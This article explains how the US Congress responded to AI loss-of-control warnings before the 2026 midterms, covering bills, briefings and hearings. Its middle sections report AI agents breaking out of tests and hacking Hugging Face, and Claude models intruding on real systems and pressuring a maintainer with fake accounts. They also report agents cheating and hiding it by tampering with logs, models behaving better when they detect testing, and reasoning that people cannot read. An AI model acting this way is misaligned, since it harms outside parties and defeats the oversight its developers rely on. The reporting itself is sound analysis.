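# How the US Congress responded to AI loss-of-control warnings before the 2026 midterms

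## Congress, its calendar and AI policy in September 2026

In September 2026, Congress faced public warnings, some from people inside the leading AI companies, that AI systems could escape human control. No federal law dealt with that danger. Members had written bills on it, but both parties were divided over whether to pass any of them, and the midterm elections were seven weeks away.

Congress returned from recess on Monday, September 14. The House of Representatives then had four legislative days left before its members went home to campaign for the November 3 midterms, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). (Reporters used "legislative day" to mean a day when a chamber plans to meet and can vote.) House leaders had shortened the session by canceling the last two weeks of September's votes, which ABC News' *Speaker Johnson, in reversal,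 cancels House votes, leaving few days in session* (2026) described as not particularly unusual for an election year. Four legislative days also amount to less than four full days of work. Shutt (2026), in *US House leaves for campaign break without action on AI, affordability*, noted that the first House vote of a week often comes around 6:30 on Monday evening and the last on Thursday morning.

Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House, but their margin in the House was thin. Ballotpedia (2026) counted 218 Republicans and 213 Democrats on September 1, with three seats vacant and one independent who caucused with the Republicans. If everyone voted, the Republican side had 219 votes to 213, and three defections would produce a 216–216 tie. PolitiFact noted shortly before this Congress opened that a tied vote fails. In the Senate, Republicans had 53 seats to the Democrats' 47,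 counting two independents who caucused with the Democrats.

One-party control usually makes legislating easier because the two chambers can align their committee agendas and priorities, as USAFacts explains. But neither party had settled on a plan on AI, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), and some members doubted that Congress needed to do anything.

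### Timeline, June to December 2026

- June 4: Three Republicans and three Democrats in the House release a 269-page discussion draft of a national AI framework, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) has the details.
- July: The FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill from two of the same members, Jay Obernolte (a California Republican) and Lori Trahan (a Massachusetts Democrat), is before the House as H.R. 9925, the number that Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, gives.
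- Early August: The Trump administration introduces a voluntary security review for advanced models before their release.
- September 3: House leaders cancel two weeks of votes.
- September 8–12: Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quits the industry with a public warning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then urges AI companies to slow down.
- September 14: Congress returns. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demands a classified briefing on AI for all senators.
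- September 16: The House leaves a day early, without having acted on AI.
- September 29: The White House presents an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies. The vice president praises working with the companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports.
- November 3: Democrats win both chambers, which they will take over in January, as Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, notes.
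- Early December: The administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines under their nonbinding accord, including one at the end of the month for hiring outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). In the same week Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious frontier AI proposals in Congress: the MONITOR Act, a draft SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act.

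### The vocabulary of the bills

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Because the term compares a model with other current models, one that led in 2024 may no longer qualify in 2026.

That makes the idea hard to use in a statute, which needs a threshold that companies can check themselves against. Drafters therefore use a proxy, which in some cases is the computing power used in training. The June draft applies its audit and disclosure duties according to the size of the firm, covering "large frontier developers" with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An executive order that President Donald Trump signed on June 2 is based on the model instead. It directs agencies to use classified tests of cyber capability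 to determine which systems count as "covered frontier models", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. For example, someone might give an AI assistant access to their email and bank account and ask it to cancel one subscription. Cancelling the wrong one would be a mistake the user could fix. It would be loss of control if the assistant started closing accounts, carried on after the user told it to stop, and created a spare login for itself before the user changed the password. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have the government evaluate the risk of loss of control, among other incidents. The June draft would require developers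 to explain how they manage the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight.

*Catastrophic risk* is a legal term whose numerical threshold differs from bill to bill. The June draft defines it as "a foreseeable and material risk" of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Contamination of a town's water supply that put sixty residents in hospital would meet that threshold, while a self-driving van crash that injured three people would fall far short of it.

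The threshold is based on the size of the harm, while loss of control is about whether people can direct the system. Severe harm and loss of control can each occur without the other, so a bill written for one does not automatically cover the other. For example, the runaway assistant in the bank account is out of control but kills nobody, while a model that does exactly what its user asks might help a poisoner.

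### What federal law already required

In September 2026 no federal statute required a frontier developer to test a model for loss of control or catastrophic harm, to report the results, or to get permission before release. In July the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, said the federal approach relied largely on voluntary evaluations, partnerships with industry and the powers agencies already had. It asked lawmakers whether to keep to voluntary engagement or set federal requirements for testing some models before release.

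Some testing took place under agreements by Anthropic and OpenAI to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, access to major new models before and after their public release. But the agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for publishing the test results. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had put more emphasis on safety, as distinct from security against outside attackers, but Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025.

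Ted Lieu, a California Democrat in the House leadership, said in July that he could not "name a single law" from the House Republican leadership that term with guardrails on AI, in remarks posted by Ted Lieu's office (2026). This was slightly overstated, since the Take It Down Act of 2025 bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. On frontier models, however, the Research Service's account supports his claim.

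The executive branch could still choose to act in particular cases. The Research Service noted that the administration had already required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and Trump wrote in September that the government had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". But federal law did not specify in advance which dangers developers had to test for or whom they had to tell. The binding rules written for frontier developers came from the states of California, New York and Illinois, which had each enacted a frontier safety law.

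### How a bill becomes law

A bill begins when a member of either chamber introduces it, which any member can do alone. Dozens of AI bills were already in circulation in the two chambers by September 14, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Sponsors sometimes publish a discussion draft to collect comments before they introduce a bill. Some proposals that got a lot of attention in September had not yet reached that stage. John Thune, the Republican majority leader in the Senate, was working on a bill with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but they had released no text.

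The bill then goes to the committee that handles its subject, and most bills go no further. If the chair wants to advance a bill, the committee holds a markup, a meeting where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, told reporters in mid-September that his committee was working on a possible AI markup and that the question was whether the two parties could agree. Boudreaux (2026) reported in *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* that, as of August, no federal AI framework had made it out of committee in either chamber. Leaders of both parties had responded coolly to the June draft.

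Congress's committee system also complicates AI legislation. Trahan's bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would set up a testing program in the Energy Department, and a House bill from Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order model shutdowns. Those departments are overseen by different committees, which rarely act together, as eNCA observed.

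After a bill clears committee in the House, the Speaker, in 2026 Louisiana Republican Mike Johnson, decides in practice whether it gets time on the floor. The House normally adopts a resolution setting the terms of debate before it takes up a major bill. Because House rules limit debate, a united majority can pass a bill within days, but a divided one may be unable to bring bills to a vote. On June 30, House leaders canceled votes and sent members home because Republican rebels were blocking the annual defense bill to force through a voter ID measure, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. On September 1, Republicans got past a procedural vote with the help of two Democrats, according to Wu in Semafor.

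The Senate has no such general limit on debate. Ending debate takes the votes of 60 of the 100 senators, though passing the bill itself takes only a simple majority. With 53 Republicans in the Senate, an AI bill needed at least seven votes from non-Republicans to end debate, and more if any Republican did not support it. Cruz's question about bipartisan agreement therefore bore directly on whether a bill could pass.

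Both chambers must then pass the same text. If their versions differ, one chamber accepts the other's, or negotiators write a compromise and both vote again. Sponsors who doubt that their bill can pass on its own often try to attach it to a must-pass bill, such as the annual defense authorization. Wu reported in early September that any remaining House action that year would probably be limited to must-pass bills.

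Finally, the president can sign the bill or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in a full House. Trump had said repeatedly that he saw no need for new restrictions on AI companies, so a veto was a real possibility, and it remained one after the election. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute ten days after the election, noted that AI legislation in the new Congress would still have to survive a veto from an administration that preferred light regulation.

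A bill must also complete the whole sequence within a single two-year Congress, or it lapses. The Congress that met in September 2026 would end in early January 2027. Thune and Klobuchar had got a similar AI bill out of committee in the previous Congress, but it lapsed, and they were starting again.

### What counts as Congress having acted

Whether Congress "acted" on the warnings depends on what counts as action. Lieu told HR Brew (2024) that "Congress can take actions that are not passing laws", such as holding hearings and publicly embarrassing companies. A hearing can change what a company does, but the company is free to ignore it, which it could not do with a statute. The steps below are listed from least to most commitment.

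| Step | What it takes | What changes for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Officials or experts willing to inform members, often in private | Nothing directly; members know more |
| Hearing | A committee chair who wants one | Public questions and some pressure |
| Bill text | One member | No duty yet, but a specific proposal to support or fight |
| Committee vote | A majority of the committee | No duty yet; the full chamber can take up the bill |
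| Floor vote | A majority in the House; in the Senate, usually 60 votes to end debate and then a majority | No duty yet; one chamber has approved a text |
| Law | The same text through both chambers, then a signature or a successful override | A binding duty, from the date the law sets |

Congress does not have to take the steps in this order. Schumer was asking for a briefing on September 14, when dozens of AI bills already existed. But no federal framework for frontier AI had advanced beyond bill text.

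## Weighing the warnings

The warnings that reached Congress in September ranged from a documented break-in at another company's servers to a claim that AI could kill everyone within ten years. A member could believe the first but doubt the second. The credibility of each warning depended largely on what the speakers had been able to see and what they stood to gain.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

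Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X on September 8 that he was quitting Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) quoted his accusation that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Coxon also wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade.

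Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, traced the alarm on Capitol Hill to a post that had more than 115 million views by the next day. By that Friday, dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action.

Coxon's most quoted sentence is about what AI developers believe. He could report that firsthand, and colleagues still at Anthropic soon confirmed it in public. His three years inside two leading companies also give some weight to his opinion on whether the developers are right, but they do not settle the question.

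Coxon's case fits poorly with skeptics' long-standing suspicion, noted by Huamani, that AI companies advertise doom to make their products seem all-powerful. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still owned a stake in OpenAI, but it would probably lose value if his warning led Congress to slow the industry.

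He did not accuse Anthropic of a specific lapse, and he said in the same interview that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared what would happen later because, he said, a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". His warning gave Congress a reason to worry about incentives, but no alleged misconduct to investigate.

Coxon made one observation that other people could check, that models now detect when someone is testing them. If they do, a good test result is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary use.

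### The 10 percent estimate

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He also said Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

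A 10 percent chance spread evenly over ten years is about 1 percent a year. Hubinger presented the 10 percent figure as a personal view, and there is no record of past cases to calculate it from. Nobody can check it as they would a weather forecaster's 10 percent, by counting how often it rained on days with that forecast.

The number could still matter to a legislator who thought it far too high. If the true figure were 1 percent, a tenth of Hubinger's, the expected toll in a country of about 340 million people would be 3.4 million deaths. That would justify a good deal of safety regulation. But this argument works for almost any made-up number, so it cannot replace evidence that the danger is real.

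Hubinger and Marks also worked at Anthropic, which attracts people worried about AI. Its founders left OpenAI in 2021 and have pitched their company as the more safety-minded of the two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that many recruits had joined because of some responsible practice they knew the company for. Agreement among Anthropic staff is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among a random sample of AI researchers.

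In that essay, Amodei also argued that the risk of disaster from AI depends on what developers and governments do, and he rejected the comparison to a roll of dice with fixed odds. On that view, Hubinger's figure is partly a guess about how well they will do. The figure also concerns future systems. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported that Hubinger judged current models low-risk.

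Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan is better evidence than his number. He leads the work in question, so he was in a position to know, and the admission reflected badly on his employer.

### What happened in the summer tests

Congress also had evidence from incidents, which was firmer than anyone's opinion. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to test how well they could hack, and the models were looking for the answers to that test.

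OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account a month later. The AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision, had shared discoveries on an improvised message board and divided up the work, but the break-in did not improve their scores. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed that against its goal of finding a solution.

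The harm was small. The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI reported no effect on its products or its customers' data.

The slow detection is more worrying. An OpenAI team noticed some of the unapproved messaging and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not grasp its significance. Their fixes cleared the message board, but by July 8 the agents had rebuilt it and were back online. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems and announced it on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert three days later, and its staff connected it to Hugging Face on July 20.

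This comes close to loss of control. The agents acted against their operators' intentions, and OpenAI's attempts to contain them failed for two weeks, largely because the people in charge did not know what they were containing. Once they knew, they began stopping the test runs and locked away the model mainly responsible. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot".

Outside investigators corroborated the core facts of OpenAI's account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also found that agents had coordinated a multi-day hack over an unauthorized message board. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of frontier models, conducted the investigation with a contractor for the safety group Redwood Research.

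Anthropic's incidents were different from OpenAI's, although news reports often conflated them. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own hacking tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had entered a real organization's systems, which it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. The models did not need to break out of their testing environments, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner had left the internet connection on, even though their instructions described the test as a simulation. Huamani, for example, wrote that both companies' models had broken out.

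Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen data. But two of the three organizations did not notice the intrusion until Anthropic told them, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026).

On September 9, the day after Coxon's post, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million records, many of them unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as severe. This suggests, reassuringly, that such break-ins were rare. However, the search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it would not have caught other kinds of misconduct, and Anthropic relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million records that the first pass flagged. Anthropic also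 signed an agreement with METR for an outside investigation, initially lasting eight weeks.

Leaving the connection on was human error, but Anthropic did not blame that alone. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* listed two alignment problems alongside the security failure, one of them "motivated reasoning", which means reaching a conclusion because it is convenient.

The incidents showed that frontier models with reduced safeguards will sometimes attack outsiders' systems to achieve a narrow goal, and that their developers may take weeks or months to notice. Some advocates drew a much larger conclusion. In a September 16 letter to senators, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organizations said that the incidents and the whistleblowers' accounts made the danger clear (ARI 2026). They called the risks from the most advanced systems catastrophic and "plausibly existential".

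The incidents support the catastrophic part of that claim much better than the existential part. It is easy to imagine a more capable group of agents causing more than $1 billion in damage, the threshold in the June draft bill, but human extinction would require further steps.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei (2026) supplied some of those steps on Saturday, September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One of his two reasons for slowing down was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI does more and more of the research that produces better AI, with less and less human direction. He wrote that, if left unchecked, it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the systems.

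His other reason was the OpenAI incident. It had done little damage, but Amodei thought a swarm of more capable but similarly misaligned agents could be catastrophic. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

He also explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because studying the weak models of the time would reveal little about controlling powerful ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models could deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers had something useful to study. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He asked for slower progress and said explicitly that he did not mean a halt.

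One advantage of the forecast about the internet is that events can prove it wrong. It covers the period from about March to September 2027, so in early December 2026 it was too early to judge. It also assumes that models will grow more capable without becoming better behaved, an assumption that deserves scrutiny.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also develops AI, agreed within hours. By that night, the four biggest AI labs had all endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Their agreement was not fully independent confirmation. Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centers (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*), and all the companies stood to gain from a slowdown that bound their competitors, since any company that slowed alone would fall behind.

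Critics thought Amodei had more to gain than most. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of making a case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) believed that Amodei was sincere but argued that every one of his proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic wanted the government to require testing and auditing that the company already did. Karpf also observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share offering.

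There is some evidence on the other side. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, without waiting for rivals to do the same, and by November it had begun working with them. OpenAI had said in August that it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, over cybersecurity concerns. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the automation of AI development, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Most of the signatories do not set company strategy, though many presumably own shares.

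Karpf's objection is strongest against Amodei's proposals. An executive can be right about a danger and still recommend the remedy that suits his company. As for the danger, the claim that AI research was speeding up was about Anthropic's own work, and someone with access to the company's records could test it.

### Evidence from October and November

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, and on November 5, 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

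This is the best support for the September warnings from outside the companies, and it bears directly on Amodei's first reason. It covers only one company, and only tasks with a clear measure of success. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so readers have to take METR's judgment largely on trust.

Karpf quoted the writer SE Gyges, who held that METR was not meaningfully independent of Anthropic and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it. But METR said in November that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which an evaluator under Anthropic's control would be unlikely to volunteer. The understatement is also hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic was exaggerating its progress to impress investors.

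On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy. The policy counts a speed-up that the company either observes or expects. Anthropic said it was relying on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current ones. The statement therefore adds little to METR's measurement, but it does show that Anthropic was willing to repeat the September forecast in a document where misleading investors can lead to lawsuits.

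The most useful new evidence on Amodei's second reason, the behavior of the models, came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. In a July test, Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given it internet access and was running it without its cyber safeguards, as Anthropic noted at the time. In October the institute published a detailed account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute reported no resulting harm. In its own assessment that month, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

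The institute's researchers then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked no less often, though when the researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. These results weaken the most charitable explanation of Anthropic's own incidents, that Claude attacked real systems only because it mistook them for simulated ones. They don't rule it out, because a model may not believe what a tester tells it.

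Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, which counts against Amodei's assumption that capability would grow while behavior stayed the same. But the newer models also wrote more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may come from models behaving well when they think they are being observed. Coxon had described this problem in September.

### The case against the extinction claim

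President Trump told reporters on September 13 that "very negative forces" were raising fears of "things that won't happen", The Times of Israel reported. He gave no reason for this view in those remarks and turned to the need to stay ahead of China. He did not say which fears he meant, but if they included AI agents breaking into outside companies' systems, that had already happened.

Speaker Mike Johnson said that lawmakers should not panic. He warned that the United States would lose the race with China if Congress held "some sort of emergency session" to regulate AI, eNCA reported. His argument was mainly about the harm of acting in haste, and it could be correct even if Coxon was right about the danger.

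Computer scientist Cal Newport gave his reasons for doubting the extinction claim in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He began by asking what kind of system Hubinger could have in mind. He explained that an AI agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step, carries out that step and updates its record of the situation. Millions of programmers use such agents, he said, and nobody worries about those going rogue.

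Newport argued that the agents in the summer's incidents were unusual. They had hacking tools and a language model with its guardrails removed, and they ran for long periods, sometimes days, with no human supervision and few checks on what they could do. He concluded that the danger comes from one narrow kind of system, which the companies could stop developing with almost no loss of revenue. He did not believe such agents could become superintelligent on their own, because language models' abilities are more uneven and limited than the companies' announcements suggest.

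The incident records partly support Newport. All four of Anthropic's cases came from hacking tests that the same partner had built. Newport also cited an OpenAI scan of tens of millions of coding-agent records that found no high-severity incidents. But OpenAI traced the first unapproved messages between agents to a training run in May, well before the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It also found that cheating and unauthorized communication became more common as that training went on. So the serious damage has occurred only in the kind of setup Newport describes, but the underlying tendencies have also appeared outside it.

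The main disagreement is over whether language-model agents will reach a limit in what they can do. If they do, the danger probably won't go beyond very expensive hacking. If AI keeps accelerating AI research, there may be no limit low enough to rely on for safety. METR's estimate supports Amodei's view of the pace of progress. But METR measured well-specified tasks, where one would expect an uneven technology to do best, so its estimate doesn't refute Newport's doubts about other tasks.

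Newport still suggested that it might be Congress's turn to act. He wrote that "you don't need superintelligence to create a super amount of harm".

"I think he's wrong," the top Democrat on one congressional committee said of Coxon, speaking anonymously to Solender. The lawmaker added that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. That is a sensible rule of thumb for someone who hears from lobbyists all day, but it is a judgment of the messenger and does not address the incident reports. The lawmaker conceded that Capitol Hill needed to get "a better handle" on AI.

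## Getting classified and expert briefings

Members of Congress who wanted to understand AI better were limited partly by what information they could get. The logs of the summer's break-ins belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Trump's June order called for classified tests of models' hacking abilities. To learn more than the newspapers reported, members had to persuade or compel someone to share information. Apart from writing letters, they had four main ways to do that.

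| Channel | Who can arrange it | Who attends | What members may repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified all-senators briefing | Senate leaders, if the administration agrees to send officials | Senators, the officials and sometimes a few cleared staff | General impressions, but no classified facts |
| Private expert briefing | Any member | Whoever accepts the invitation | Whatever the host's ground rules allow |
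| Public hearing | Normally the chair of a committee or subcommittee | Committee members, witnesses, press and public | Everything |
| Subpoena | A committee, under its own rules | The person or company that must testify or hand over records | Everything, if the committee takes the evidence in public |

The rules on classified information are the strictest. If officials told senators in a classified briefing that a model had found a way to disable a common type of water pump, a senator could say afterwards that the briefing was alarming, but could not mention the pump. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say on the floor, but the Senate can expel a senator who reveals its confidential business.

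Only a subpoena can force a company to talk, and the minority party cannot issue one alone. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August, House Democrats wanted the chief executives of AI companies to testify under oath, but only Speaker Johnson could make that happen. They sent OpenAI 23 questions, which it had no legal duty to answer, including whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. Democrats were also preparing a select committee on AI with subpoena power in case they won the House, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026).

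### Schumer's demand for a classified briefing

On September 14, the day Congress returned, Chuck Schumer called for senior administration officials to give all senators a classified briefing on AI. Fingerlakes1.com's *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026) lists the three subjects he wanted them to cover.

Schumer asked first about the government's testing of frontier models before release. He wanted to know what safeguards were in place and how officials assessed potentially severe risks. The White House had finished its framework for the voluntary security review in August but had not published it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) also reported.

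Second, he asked what the administration was doing to keep advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment and other critical technology from reaching China and supporting its military. Third, he asked how the government planned to defend hospitals, water systems, energy grids, schools, election systems and telecommunications networks against cyberattacks that use AI.

Schumer justified his demand for a briefing by citing industry leaders' warnings about the pace and risks of AI development and by criticizing the administration. He said officials should answer senators' questions about safety, and that Congress might need to act if the administration did not. He did not say which officials should attend or propose a date.

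Much of this had little to do with loss of control, since chip exports and AI-assisted hacking are mainly about what people do with AI. Only the first subject was clearly broad enough to include models that act against their own developers. Schumer's statement did not document such a case, although OpenAI had disclosed one in July.

His subjects suited a classified session. Intelligence agencies were likely to know about chip smuggling and foreign hackers, and the government's cyber tests were secret. But the best records on loss of control were the companies' logs, and administration officials may well have known less about those than the outside investigators who had studied the break-in.

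There appears to be no public record that the briefing had taken place by early December, or that the administration had answered. Schumer's previous classified briefing drew public notice, though such a briefing could pass without it. He announced three senators-only sessions on AI in 2023, including the first classified one, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing Historic and Vital All Senators Briefings*. About 70 senators attended the classified session on July 11, and Schumer called it a "candid, wake up call" the next day, according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says*. The briefers included the deputy defense secretary and the director of national intelligence.

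Schumer was majority leader then, and those officials worked for a president of his own party. In 2026 he led the minority and needed help from an administration he was criticizing. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that the testing framework was still unreleased on October 6, when two Democratic senators were asking officials about the industry's influence on it. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, had also pressed the White House in late September, about AI-enabled attacks, according to *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (Gold, 2026).

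### Sanders's private briefing

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, could organize briefings without the administration's cooperation. Earlier in the year, he had brought American and Chinese computer scientists together for a panel (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*). The day after Coxon's resignation, he invited senators of both parties to a private briefing on September 16. In his letter, he cited Coxon's post and said that Congress needed "SERIOUS discussions" (Curi, 2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*).

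The session was to last an hour, with three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist often called the "Godfather of AI"; Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for more caution in AI development; and Ajeya Cotra, who had taken part in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Stan (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak.

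Cotra was probably the most useful of the three to an undecided senator, because she could describe what the agents had done without asking anyone to accept a forecast. But the list of speakers was one-sided. Sanders, who already had legislation to pause AI development, had not arranged for a prominent skeptic to argue with Hinton and Tegmark. A senator would have had to look elsewhere for Newport's case that the danger was limited to one unusual kind of system.

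Three days later, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) referred to a bipartisan Senate briefing that had already happened. Tegmark told Cirrone that concern about AI was finally gaining attention in Washington, and called for an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves new drugs. Tegmark has campaigned for this for years, so his optimism is weak evidence of what the senators thought. There seems to be no senator's account of what they took from the briefing and no published count of attendees, in total or by party, so "bipartisan" may describe who was invited more accurately than who attended.

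### The September 30 hearing and the others

The fullest public examination of loss of control that autumn was a Senate hearing on September 30 titled "Rogue AI". Josh Hawley held it as chair of a Homeland Security subcommittee that handles disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census.

*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports the figures that Chris Painter, the president of METR, gave senators on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them joined the unauthorized message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents, or 7 percent of those launched, took part in compromising Hugging Face, which their operators had never asked them to do.

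Painter also said that the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. This is more troubling than the head count, because people who oversee AI agents rely on logs to find out what happened, and Congress indirectly relies on them too.

Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways people could not reliably read. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in text that was only partly in English and that people could not fully understand. Hobbhahn said there was no reliable technical solution yet.

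Other testimony was about people using AI to carry out attacks. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company, described an attempted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system pointed the attacker toward the network that runs the equipment and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default credentials. Such attacks are a serious danger, but the remedy is fairly ordinary, and they have little in common with agents that deceive their own developer. The hearing's full title, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", covered both kinds of threat.

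Sam Altman had declined an invitation to testify, according to Hawley. Hawley had also sent him 16 questions about the break-in, with answers due October 1, a day after the hearing. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported that senators from both parties had made separate demands of OpenAI.

Hawley said he was unsure that AI would cause human extinction, but was deeply concerned about the attacks. He also complained that AI executives, none of whom were there to respond, wanted regulation only if they could "write all the regulations", according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

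The New York City Council had better attendance than Congress. According to Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, the council heard testimony from Coxon on October 5 and publicly questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, which could not say how big the risk of losing control was.

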